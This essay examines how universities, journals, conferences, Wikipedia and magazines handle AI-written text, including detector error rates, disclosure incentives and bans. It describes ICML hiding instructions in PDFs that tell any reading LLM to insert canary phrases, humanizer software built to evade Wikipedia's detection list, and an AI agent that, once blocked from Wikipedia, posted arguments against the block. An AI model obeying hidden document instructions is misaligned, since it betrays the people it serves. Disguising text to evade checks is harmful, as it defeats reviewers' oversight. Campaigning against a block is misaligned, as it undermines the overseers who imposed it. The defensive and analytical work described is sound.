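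Universities have usually estimated false flags by multiplying the number of papers checked by a false positive rate. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo by a vice provost of Washington State University, notes that Turnitin analysed 148,547 assessments there in autumn 2024. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 1,485 would have been wrongly flagged. Vanderbilt University did the same calculation in 2023 and estimated 750 false flags among 75,000 papers.

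These totals need to be compared with the number of correct flags. In its first three months, Turnitin's detector rated at least 20% of the text as AI-written in 10.3% of papers. If it flagged WSU's assessments at the same rate, it produced about 15,300 flags, of which roughly one in ten was false. At a false positive rate of 2%, the upper end of the range Davis gives, about one in five would be false. Most flags would still be correct, so a flag would be a good reason to look further, but teachers who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse many students.

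The university's disciplinary records are firmer evidence because they count decisions. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the AI cases before its hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted only a detector result, which the university does not accept as sufficient evidence. These findings don't show that the students had written their own work. The process failed in each case, either by putting an innocent student through a hearing or by letting a guilty one go.

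Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Ken Sahib, a multilingual student at Berkeley College in New York, received a zero for summarizing a reading because of suspected AI use. Goldbach, who built plagiarism-detection software before generative AI, argues that such accusations are legally weak. A plagiarism case rested on a matching sentence and a publication date, which held up in a hearing. A detector produces a number without explaining why it flagged the text, and Goldbach warns that a university relying on that number can lose in court.

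### Universities that switched detectors off

Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, and many universities have since done the same for various reasons. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability, bias against students whose first language is not English, and the price in US dollars. In tests by Waterloo staff, the detector more than once rated human writing as 100% AI-generated. Waterloo concluded that no product on the market can identify AI text effectively. That conclusion is too strong for undisguised text, which the leading detectors now catch almost every time, but a university can reasonably decide that the detectors' errors do more harm than their correct detections do good.

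WSU cancelled its contract in February 2026. Besides the false flags, Davis cited growing distress among accused students and noted that only instructors see the detector's output, so students can't raise a problem before the instructor does. The memo lists six other large American universities that do not allow the software in misconduct cases, including Michigan State and the University of Washington.

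The University of New England in Australia gave a different reason for turning off its detector that same month. Its new assessment system lets students use AI freely in learning tasks and certifies their ability through tasks done under controlled conditions. The university no longer needed a detector because it had no ban on AI in unsupervised work to enforce.

A university may drop Turnitin for reasons other than AI detection. Capilano University in Canada announced in *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) that its whole licence would end, including the plagiarism check. It cited budget cuts and privacy as well as the tool's effectiveness. The university had never enabled the AI detector.

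Other universities decided against detectors from the start or give them only a minor role. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), the University of Wisconsin–Madison chose not to offer one, and Yale keeps Turnitin's detector switched off. Of the nine South African universities that Mashabane asked about their practice for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026), some had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many said that a detector's result cannot be conclusive evidence of misconduct. Mario Landman, of a private South African education group, told Davison that detectors' bias against second-language writers is especially damaging in a multilingual country.

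Universities that have given up on detectors have done so mainly because the tools lead to false accusations against honest students, and much less because dishonest students evade them. Davis mentions the "cat and mouse game" between detectors and humanizers, and Landman says that detection rates fall once students edit the text, but neither makes evasion the main objection.

### Do detectors deter anyone?

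Some teachers at WSU wanted to keep the detector, according to a forum post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. When it flagged an essay, they had compared the essay with the student's earlier work or looked for firmer evidence. They complained that the memo based its argument on a misuse the university already prohibited. They also asked what data supported the claim of student distress, and what would help teachers of online and writing-heavy courses, where in-person assessment is often impractical. In its reply, the Senate agreed that faculty should have had more notice, but offered only further discussion in place of the detector.

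They used the detector in the one way that Do, a critic, also considers defensible. But a third of the university's AI hearings failed for lack of other evidence, which means many instructors had not used it that way.

Teachers can't count on ordinary marking to discourage AI use instead. Goldbach cites research drawing on 244 staff and 91 students, published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE. It found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement, sometimes in minutes. Where AI text is at least as good as the student's own, marking for quality rewards the student who uses AI.

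In a survey described in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*, 66% of students thought that a university would probably catch someone who submitted work created entirely by AI, though only 24% thought it very likely. With the payoffs in the essay example, a student who puts the chance above about 26% does better to write the essay than to hand in plain AI text. Such beliefs should therefore deter plain copying. They may not deter rewriting AI text, which the question didn't cover, and a student who is sure that plain AI text will be caught has more reason to disguise it.

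Rules may also work on students who give little thought to detection. In the survey at seven UK universities, 67% of AI users said they would not use it for any part of an assessment if told not to, and 5.2% of habitual users admitted using it most or all of the time when they knew it was forbidden. Students have a reason to understate forbidden use, even in a survey. Still, if only half of those who say they would comply do so, a ban prevents a good deal of AI use without catching anybody.

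Students' expectations about their classmates matter too. Turnitin's presentation cites a 2026 Digital Education Council survey in which 60% of students worldwide, and 73% in the US and Canada, worried that classmates might misuse AI. The presentation also says that professors who use Clarity have heard from students who are relieved to write in it because they no longer feel they must use AI to keep up. The model of peer behaviour in which each student does better by doing what the others do would predict this. But the evidence for this relief is what students told professors and professors told Turnitin, which sells Clarity, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

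Early figures on cheating do not help in judging detectors. Stanford researchers polled students at 40 high schools in 2023 and found that 60–70% admitted to cheating, the same as in the years before ChatGPT, according to Education Week (2024). The rate did not change once schools had AI and detectors, and cheating with AI may have replaced older methods.

None of these records compares similar courses with and without a detector, so they can't show whether detectors deter students from using AI. The rise in AI text since 2023 could mean that detectors don't deter students, or that they prevented a much larger rise. Universities that switched detectors off make this comparison possible. WSU did so in the middle of a term, so researchers could compare essays from the same courses before and after the change, with universities that kept the detector as a control group. Counting flagged texts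 would still miss humanized essays. Results in supervised exams would be a useful second measure, since students who stopped writing their own essays should eventually do worse there, however well they hid it.

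## Evidence from journals and peer review

Universities keep their students' essays private, but journals publish the papers they accept, so researchers can study how authors' writing changed when the rules changed. Long before ChatGPT, journals used software to find plagiarism by comparing manuscripts with earlier publications. Some authors appear to have evaded that check by having a program reword copied text.

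### Tortured phrases

In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov described published papers in which strange synonyms had replaced standard technical terms. Artificial intelligence became "counterfeit consciousness", signal to noise became "flag to clamor", and random forest, a common machine-learning method, became "arbitrary timberland". They searched a large database of scholarly publications for 30 such phrases and found the most matches in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an Elsevier journal. The journal's average time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 202 days in 2018–2020 to 42 days in early 2021, which suggests that nobody was reading the manuscripts closely. Some of the papers also cited literature that does not exist.

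Cabanac and colleagues suspected that authors whose papers contained tortured phrases had misused tools for translating, rewriting or generating text, and they found free rewriting websites whose output was full of such phrases. A later paper on the visualization literature, *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), defines tortured phrases as the products of paraphrasing tools that authors use to escape plagiarism detection. This explanation is plausible because a copied passage with a synonym in every line no longer matches its source. But nobody observed the authors using the tools this way, and bad machine translation could produce some of the same phrases.

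If the explanation is right, tortured phrases are the clearest case of a check on a text's origin making the text worse. The authors started with a passage that made sense and submitted one that did not, because the original would have failed the check. This damage is also easier to count than the loss of a writer's voice. But the check did not displace good writing, since without it these authors would probably have submitted the copied passage unchanged, and the journal would have printed readable but plagiarized text.

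The synonyms eventually exposed the papers. Cabanac and others built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches the scientific literature for known tortured phrases. A person then checks each match, because an article about tortured phrases also triggers the screener. This method works only against crude tools. A current language model normally keeps a fixed term such as "random forest", and a list of odd phrases would not catch the names and numbers that today's humanizers alter.

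### Journals with and without AI policies

Most journals responded to ChatGPT with a disclosure rule, and He and Bu examined whether having a policy made a difference. They estimated how much of the text in each month's abstracts came from AI, using 5.2 million papers published in 5,114 journals between January 2021 and June 2025. They modeled the abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing and found the mixture that best explained how often each adjective appeared. This method works for large groups of papers but cannot identify individual AI-written ones.

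About 70% of the journals had a policy by January 2025. The estimated share of AI text rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without a policy, and the monthly growth rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The same was true within academic fields, for authors in English-speaking and other countries, and for journals with many or few open-access papers. Three other methods, including an online detector and a count of 110 words typical of AI, produced similar trends.

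This result provides almost no evidence about bans. Only 27 of the roughly 3,600 policies prohibited AI text, and He and Bu grouped them with the disclosure rules. A disclosure rule permits AI text, so there was little reason to expect it to slow the growth. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so a journal that adopted one in late 2024 counts as having a policy even for its 2023 papers. Papers also take months to get from submission to publication. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals had a disclosure rule, so many journals in the no-policy group were about to adopt one.

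The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2026, and a letter by Wang criticized it for these gaps. *Reply to Wang* (He and Bu, 2026) answers that their study was not an attempt to measure the effect of each journal's policy. It claims only that journal policies as a whole have produced neither restraint nor openness about AI use.

He and Bu's evidence on openness is stronger. The share of papers declaring AI help with the writing rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then, they estimated, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that declared it, which implies signs of AI in roughly 17% of papers. Two-thirds of the 76 declarations they found were in journals with an AI policy. Since 70% of the journals had one, that is about what we would expect if the policies made no difference, assuming the papers were spread evenly across journals.

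He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, and some journals collect declarations in a submission form or cover letter that readers never see. Asking every author directly seems to produce more declarations. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that authors declared AI use in 5.7% of the 25,114 manuscripts submitted between then and November. Most of those who declared it said they had used AI to improve their writing. In surveys, 50–76% of researchers say they use AI in their research, though that includes uses unrelated to writing papers.

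The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) also requires disclosure, and compliance there was somewhat better. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of AACR authors disclosed their use of AI.

Some undisclosed AI use breaks no rule, because some publishers do not require authors to declare "light editing". He and Bu's method cannot distinguish polishing from writing. Glynn, a critic of their conclusions, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that publishers should remove this exemption because nobody can say where light editing ends.

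### Why authors do not declare AI use

Many researchers are willing to hide AI use. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers that asked whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had, and 47% said they had not but would be willing to.

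One reason to conceal AI use is that people think less of those who admit to it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that disclosure lowers trust whether it is voluntary or compulsory. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

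Other experiments had similar results. Reif, Larrick and Soll, as described in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026), found that employees who get help from AI seem less competent and less motivated than those who get help from people. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book appointments with the doctors who used it. These experiments did not test how editors judge papers, but authors may well expect editors to judge them in the same way.

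Schilke and Reimann also found that being exposed by someone else reduces trust more than disclosing does, so whether an author benefits from staying silent depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, an author who cared only about reputation would do better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 50%. Authors who submit to a journal that does not screen papers have little reason to think the chance is that high. Schilke and Reimann write in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that nobody knows whether the trust penalty will shrink as AI use becomes normal.

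Authors can also fail to declare AI use without meaning to hide it. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had written with AI often could not tell a week later which sentences were their own. Policies give little guidance on what a declaration should contain. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form that guides authors through the possible uses of AI and then drafts a statement, and tested it on 31 academic authors. The statements were more complete than those the same authors wrote without the form, and the authors felt no less comfortable with them. But the researchers asked every participant for a statement, so the test does not show that a form would persuade authors to declare AI use if they prefer to say nothing.

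Another approach is to penalize authors who don't disclose their use of AI. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced that for 2026 it would reject papers without review if their authors had used an LLM extensively and not disclosed it. This gives heavy users of AI a reason to declare it, provided they expect the conference to detect undisclosed use.

### Words that authors stop using

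Authors also seem to remove the signs of AI from their papers. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) is a study of arXiv abstracts. "Delve" and several other words that ChatGPT overused became much rarer soon after people pointed them out in early 2024, while "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that some authors had started to edit AI output or choose more carefully among its versions.

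Replacing "delve" with "examine" to hide AI use does not make a paper more accurate. But "delve" may have become rarer for more innocent reasons. AI companies may have changed their models. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) connects overused words with the training stage in which a model learns from human feedback, so a change at that stage could have made "delve" rarer in ChatGPT's output without any author deleting it. Authors who never use AI may also avoid the word now, like the students who changed their own prose for fear of detectors. Others may have come to see it as a cliché.

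*How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers, and shows that on most measures academic writing there was also changing long before LLMs. Over that time, use of the passive voice fell by almost half, authors came to refer to themselves about twice as often, and the median paper grew from 2,704 words in the 1980s to 10,973 in 2026. However, slow trends like these cannot explain why the use of a word surges and then collapses within a couple of years.

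They also do not explain why words typical of AI increasingly appear together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT* (2025) found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. The paper treats such figures as evidence of changing language and cautions against reading them as direct proof of how authors use AI. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarizes a stronger sign that AI caused the rise, from Mak and Walasek's study of 4,820 student reports. When Mak and Walasek had a GPT model rewrite reports from before ChatGPT's release, the rewrites showed several of the changes that appeared in student writing afterward. The cause of the later decline in words such as "delve" is less certain.

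Removing the best-known signs of AI writing leaves others in place. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* is about the rise of antithesis, a sentence pattern built on contrast, in papers on language technology. Authors who drop words typical of AI lower word-based estimates, so the true increase in AI text was probably at least as large as He and Bu estimated.

Few journals ban AI text, so bans cannot account for most of this editing. If authors are deliberately removing signs of AI from papers in which they could have used it openly, they probably fear the same loss of trust that discourages disclosure. Replacing a ban with a disclosure rule would then leave much of the incentive to hide AI use in place.

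### A ban on AI-written papers

The NeurIPS position-paper track banned AI-written text in 2026, and its chairs compared that year's submissions with those from 2025. At the default settings of Pangram, an AI-text detector, the share of papers scoring at least 50% rose from 28.5% to 70.5%. In NeurIPS's evaluations and datasets track, it rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. AI writing was spreading quickly in both tracks, so the ban may have slowed the increase, but it did not stop most authors from submitting text that looked AI-written.

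The rule allowed copy-editing, which might have explained some of the high scores. To test this, the chairs took passages from ten papers written before ChatGPT and had an AI model edit or rewrite them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, even those that changed the wording substantially. In Karr and colleagues' experiment, Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that an AI model had reworked. The instructions may explain the difference, since Karr and colleagues asked for prose that sounded more human. But ten papers are too few to settle how often detectors flag permitted editing.

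The chairs acted only in the most obvious cases. With the shorter text windows, about 600 of the 969 submissions scored at least 50%. The chairs rejected, or demanded proof for, about half of these, and the other 300 or so went to review.

A ban on AI text could still raise quality if AI-written papers tend to be worse, and there is some evidence that they are. *An analysis of AI generated content* applied the same scoring method to papers from a research workshop and found that the best ones were still mostly human-written. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale found that editors at ten AACR journals rejected manuscripts containing AI text before peer review much more often than other manuscripts. But editors may also mark down prose that sounds like a chatbot, as the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did.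 Both analyses also rely on detectors, so they count only the AI papers whose authors did not hide their use of AI well.

### Bans on AI in peer review

Bans are more common for peer reviewers than for authors, partly because reviewers handle confidential material. The AATS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Peer Review Process* forbids reviewers for its surgical journals from using generative AI to evaluate manuscripts, and warns that uploading a manuscript may violate the authors' confidentiality. That concern applies no matter how well the review is written.

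AACR banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. It flagged 46 in one quarter and 34 in the next, after the ban took effect. That is a drop of 26%, not the more than 50% they report, and counts this small can easily differ by that much by chance. The increase then resumed. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, or about 87 per quarter, so any effect of the ban lasted a few months at most.

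Very few of these flags are likely to be false, because the detector flagged only 4 of 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT. But the count misses reviewers who responded to the ban by disguising their AI text. Reviewers also risked little by breaking the ban at the time. Briefly's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* quotes AACR as intending "to start screening" all incoming manuscripts and reviews, after the period the study covers.

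The best evidence on what a ban does comes from a randomized experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. One of ICML's two reviewer policies banned LLMs completely. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, worked with the organizers to randomly assign 1,920 reviewers who had agreed to either policy to one of the two. They also randomly selected 10% of the papers whose authors allowed limited AI use and moved them to the ban. After the review process ended, they surveyed reviewers anonymously.

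| Measure | LLMs banned | Limited use allowed | Randomized comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that Pangram classified as human-written | 48.2% | 35.4% | Yes |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% | No |
| Reviews caught by ICML's hidden-phrase check | 1.5% | 2.9% | No |
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Yes |
| Average paper score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | Yes |
| Average review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | Yes |

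The ban reduced AI use, but not by much. According to Pangram, it cut the share of reviews containing AI text from about 65% to 52%. The survey suggests a much larger effect, but only about one in thirteen invitees answered, and reviewers whom ICML had already caught could not take part. Respondents may also have understated their use of AI. Some of the flags under the ban may come from grammar checkers, which the policy tolerated. Still, many reviewers seem to follow such rules. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 62% mentioned compliance with the policy.

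Even under the more permissive policy, which allowed some AI use, 36.5% of reviewers admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as having an LLM suggest criticisms of the paper or draft part of the review. Reviewers who thought they might have overstepped often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what the policy allowed. Others disagreed about how to respond to the difficulty of enforcement. Some wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand, while others thought that unenforceable restrictions mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

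The policies led to almost identical scores and decisions. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews, rated the reviews of papers under the permissive policy slightly higher in quality, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. About half of that difference disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for those reviews being longer. When they compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers under different policies, the ratings did not differ. According to the chairs' ratings, then, the ban neither improved nor damaged reviews. However, those ratings may not reflect whether a review's criticisms were correct, and results from a ban that only some reviewers obey cannot show what happens when all of them do.

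ICML enforced the ban with hidden instructions instead of a detector. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), each paper's PDF contained hidden text telling any LLM that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. They put the probability of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 50 of the roughly 53,000 reviews.

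The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. ICML had required 398 of these reviewers to review because they had submitted papers, and it rejected their 497 papers. If the survey respondents were typical of the reviewers it missed, the trap caught about one in six of those who broke the ban. It did much worse when measured by reviews, catching 1.5% of them, while Pangram found AI text in about half.

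Agarwal and colleagues had expected to catch only some of the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gave an LLM the PDF and pasted its answer into the review form. The detection method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and several survey respondents called it "already obsolete". Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews. Under this check, a reviewer could lose their own paper for pasting in a sound AI review but would probably keep it if they reworded a shallow one.

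## Evidence from online platforms and publishers

ICML knew who its reviewers were and could reject their papers. Wikipedia lets anyone edit, often under a pseudonym, and fiction magazines with open submissions receive stories from strangers. Wikipedia and these magazines can do little beyond refusing the text and blocking the account. Their bans mostly save time for the people who check edits and submissions.

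### Wikipedia's rules

English Wikipedia tightened its rules in steps. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes how a few editors noticed unnatural prose in articles, found they could reproduce it with ChatGPT, and founded a clean-up group, WikiProject AI Cleanup. In August 2025 the community let administrators delete unmistakably AI-written pages without the usual discussion. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), editors were not to generate new articles from scratch with LLMs. Many editors saw this guideline as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

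Wikipedia's March 2026 ban also forbids using an LLM to rewrite or add to existing articles. It passed by 40 votes to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. The heise online article *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that German-language Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February with a majority of almost two-thirds.

Wikipedia's editors justify the ban by saying that LLM text often breaks the site's core policies, which require neutral writing, reliable sources that a reader can check, and no original research. Co-founder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that newer models invent less but that the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). But AI-written text isn't always unreliable.

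AI-written text can be inaccurate even where its use is permitted. Wikipedia's LLM guideline still permits LLM translation from other language editions, subject to separate guidance. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* looks at OKA, an organisation that mostly relied on low-paid contractors. It told them to paste an article's opening section into a chatbot and consider its suggestions, but to change no content without checking that the chatbot was right. The instruction to check was sensible, but AI translations still added invented material to the encyclopedia.

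Wikipedia's ban also covers AI text that might be sound. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an AI agent, a program that acts online by itself, which had written or added to articles on subjects including Constitutional AI, a way of training models. After editors blocked it, the agent produced blog posts arguing that its edits had cited verifiable sources. The ban applies even if that is true. But Wikipedia has long required bots to get approval in advance, so the agent might have lost its account under the older rules too.

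### Fast deletion and slow deletion

A Wikipedia administrator may delete a page on sight only if it shows the most objective signs of AI, such as a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user. A high score from an AI detector doesn't count. Other suspect articles go through the ordinary deletion process, and some have stayed online for a week while editors discussed them. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has also warned people who paste in text that contains hidden data from the major chatbots.

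Deleting a chatbot's greeting from a Wikipedia page takes seconds, and it moves the page from speedy deletion to a slower process. The page can then stay online for up to a week and take up several volunteers' time, even if no facts have been corrected. The incentive to conceal is as strong here as anywhere. But the editors who adopted speedy deletion for AI articles had in mind people who don't bother to remove such signs. One of them argued in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* that if people can generate bogus content quickly, Wikipedia needs a way to delete it just as quickly.

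People who write their own text can also be suspected of using AI. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience reports being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly the editor's own work. Formal complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, had not resolved the matter. This account gives only one side of an ongoing dispute and doesn't show how common such accusations are.

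### Publishing the signs

WikiProject AI Cleanup keeps a public list of the habits that give AI text away. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing attributes many of them to models' tendency to produce whatever is statistically most likely, which replaces specific, unusual facts with flattering generalities. In the page's example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". In a real case, the article on Catalonia's statistical institute called the office's founding "a pivotal moment" for regional statistics in Spain.

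In January 2026 a developer released free software that uses Wikipedia's guide to spotting AI writing to make a chatbot's text sound more human. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes the Wikipedia volunteers' work as "weaponized". The software covers 24 of the patterns listed in the guide, and more than 1,600 people bookmarked it within about two days, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia's Guide to Spotting AI Is Now Being Used To Hide AI*. Bookmarks show interest, but it is unknown how many of those people used the software on Wikipedia.

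Such software can delete "titan of industry" from the train-coupling article, which is an improvement, but it can't restore the coupling device unless the draft mentions it somewhere. The reader gets plainer prose that is just as empty, and the reviewer loses the clue that something was missing. Wikipedia's volunteers can do the same by accident when they tidy an article. According to the page, they shouldn't treat the signs as the problem to fix, because "that could just make detection harder".

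By publishing the list, the volunteers helped both reviewers and people trying to evade them. Inexperienced reviewers, who did little better than guessing in the experiment by Russell and colleagues, gain the most. Contributors whose text has been removed can also look up why. But once somebody has turned the list into software, an evader can use it on an article in seconds, while the reviewer still has to read the whole article.

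The current edition of the list suggests that the damage has been limited so far. In October 2026, nine months after the software appeared, the most common signs in new AI text included the formatting code that chatbots produce, AI-written summaries of edits, and disclaimers about which sources were available. Anyone trying to hide their use of AI would remove those first, so many people evidently don't try, as with the undisguised essays in Turnitin's figures. The list doesn't show how many people do try, because it records only what editors recognised.

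A reader's comment under the essay on Schneier on Security claims that the editor of *Clarkesworld* has a detection method and doesn't advertise it. Writers can't turn a secret method into a checklist for evading detection, but outsiders can't measure its false positive rate and rejected authors can't contest its results. A magazine can accept these drawbacks because it has no obligation to publish anyone. Secrecy would suit Wikipedia badly because its volunteers settle disputes by arguing in public.

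Some criteria work just as well when everyone knows them. Wikipedia publicly requires that a cited source support the claim, and the only way to pass, apart from citing a book that no reviewer can get, is to comply. Miller and colleagues would call this a rule about a cause of quality, whereas "delve" and "titan of industry" are only symptoms. But a reviewer can spot "delve" instantly, while checking a footnote means finding and reading the source.

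### Whether flagged text is worse

Wiki Education is a nonprofit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia. Its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, ran every new article its programmes had produced since 2022 through the AI detector Pangram. Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles (6%), none of them from before ChatGPT, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The organisation did not object to accurate AI text, so its staff checked the flagged articles for accuracy. They found that the cited sources often did not support the text.

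Oliver Wunsch, an instructor in the programme who teaches art history at Boston College, went further, saying that he could always find some way in which flagged text failed the verifiability standard. He was speaking on a panel that included the head of the company behind Pangram. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarizes the discussion. Wunsch was looking for faults in text that was already under suspicion. Students' own writing also contains claims that their sources don't support, and without a count of those, any estimate of the difference is a guess.

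Ross has a plausible explanation for the pattern. Current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but they usually fail to match a particular claim to the source that supports it, so a true sentence may have the wrong footnote. Rewriting the text to remove signs of AI doesn't correct the footnote, and it adds a new mismatch if it changes a name or a number, as the humanizers tested by Wang and colleagues often did. Checking sources can therefore catch text that a detector misses.

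A detector can correctly flag AI text in a person's work even though someone else added it. Some of the flags on student work at Notre Dame came from AI text that was already in the Wikipedia articles the students were editing. In the first half of 2026, Wiki Education automatically emailed participants whenever Pangram flagged their edits. It used the flags to decide which text needed a closer look, but did not treat them as proof (Wiki Education, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026).

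*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, gives an earlier estimate for Wikipedia as a whole. They set their detectors to flag 1% of pages from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and examined about 3,000 articles created in August 2024. The detectors flagged about 5%, or roughly 150 articles, of which perhaps 30 would be false flags. Some of the flagged articles promoted businesses or political interests. In others, on innocuous topics, AI had probably only helped with the writing. Brooks and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the detectors miss some AI text.

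### The case for a rough filter

A defender of the ban can accept that it misses skilled evaders and catches some sound articles, and still support it because checking AI-written text takes editors' time. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal contract under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others needn't clean up after them. Schneier and Sanders note that magazines, courts and newspapers also relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. An editor told 404 Media that before the ban, more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs, and "editors were being overwhelmed".

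Wiki Education's review of its 178 flagged articles is the closest thing to a measurement of how long checking takes. It occupied about half the staff for a month. If that meant five people working half-time for 20 days, each article took more than two hours to review, whereas a chatbot writes one in under a minute.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a filter helps. A team of volunteers receives 100 drafts a week, 50 by people and 50 by AI. Sixty percent of the human drafts are sound, compared with 20% of the AI drafts. Checking a draft against its sources takes two hours and the team has 120 hours a week, so it checks 60 drafts picked at random and publishes the sound ones. The filter removes 70% of AI drafts and 1% of human drafts before anybody reads them. The table gives the number of sound articles published.

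| Situation | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 24 | 30 |
| 150 AI drafts instead of 50 | 18 | 25 |
| Most AI writers hide, so the filter catches 10% | 24 | 25 |
| AI drafts as sound as human ones | 36 | 36 |
| 200 hours, enough to check every draft | 40 | 33 |

Filtering out AI drafts helps when reviewers are short of time and AI drafts are worse than human ones. It matters more as AI drafts multiply, because they would otherwise crowd out human ones. With enough reviewers, the filter does harm by rejecting sound articles that somebody would have found. Concealment cancels nearly all of the filter's benefit. Disguised drafts still have to pass the check on sources, though, so concealment only gets them read. A ban works quite differently when it is the only check, as it nearly is for an essay whose teacher relies on a detector.

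The table also leaves out the time spent on filtering. If a volunteer spends 15 minutes checking each draft for signs of AI, that uses 25 of the 120 hours, and the number of sound articles falls from 30 back to 24. It therefore makes sense for Wikipedia's fast route to rely on signs that take seconds to see, and for pasted text to trigger an automatic warning. Long arguments over whether a paragraph sounds like a chatbot, and disputes like the 16-year editor's, use up the time that the ban is supposed to save.

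It is hard to say how closely real conditions resemble the first row. Volunteers' accounts of overload are believable, but none gives the hours spent before and after March 2026. If the ban has worked as its defenders expect, reviewers should now get through their backlog faster, and a larger share of new articles should survive a check on their sources. A researcher could look for these changes in Wikipedia's published edit histories.

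### Fiction and newspapers

Fiction has no footnotes to check, and the assumption that AI drafts are worse is shakier for fiction. In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers preferred passages written by specially trained models. But most AI-written stories that magazines receive are surely closer to the raw chatbot output that made *Clarkesworld* close submissions, and other magazines have also reported high numbers of AI submissions. Almost any filter helps editors who read such stories only to reject them.

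The magazines have a reason to care about origin that Wikipedia lacks. Schneier and Sanders point out that some readers would feel defrauded if they learned a machine had written a story, and that the extra competition hurts human authors. If readers are paying for a person's work, selling them a well-disguised AI story cheats them even when they enjoy it, much as a ghostwritten essay defeats the teacher's purpose in assigning it.

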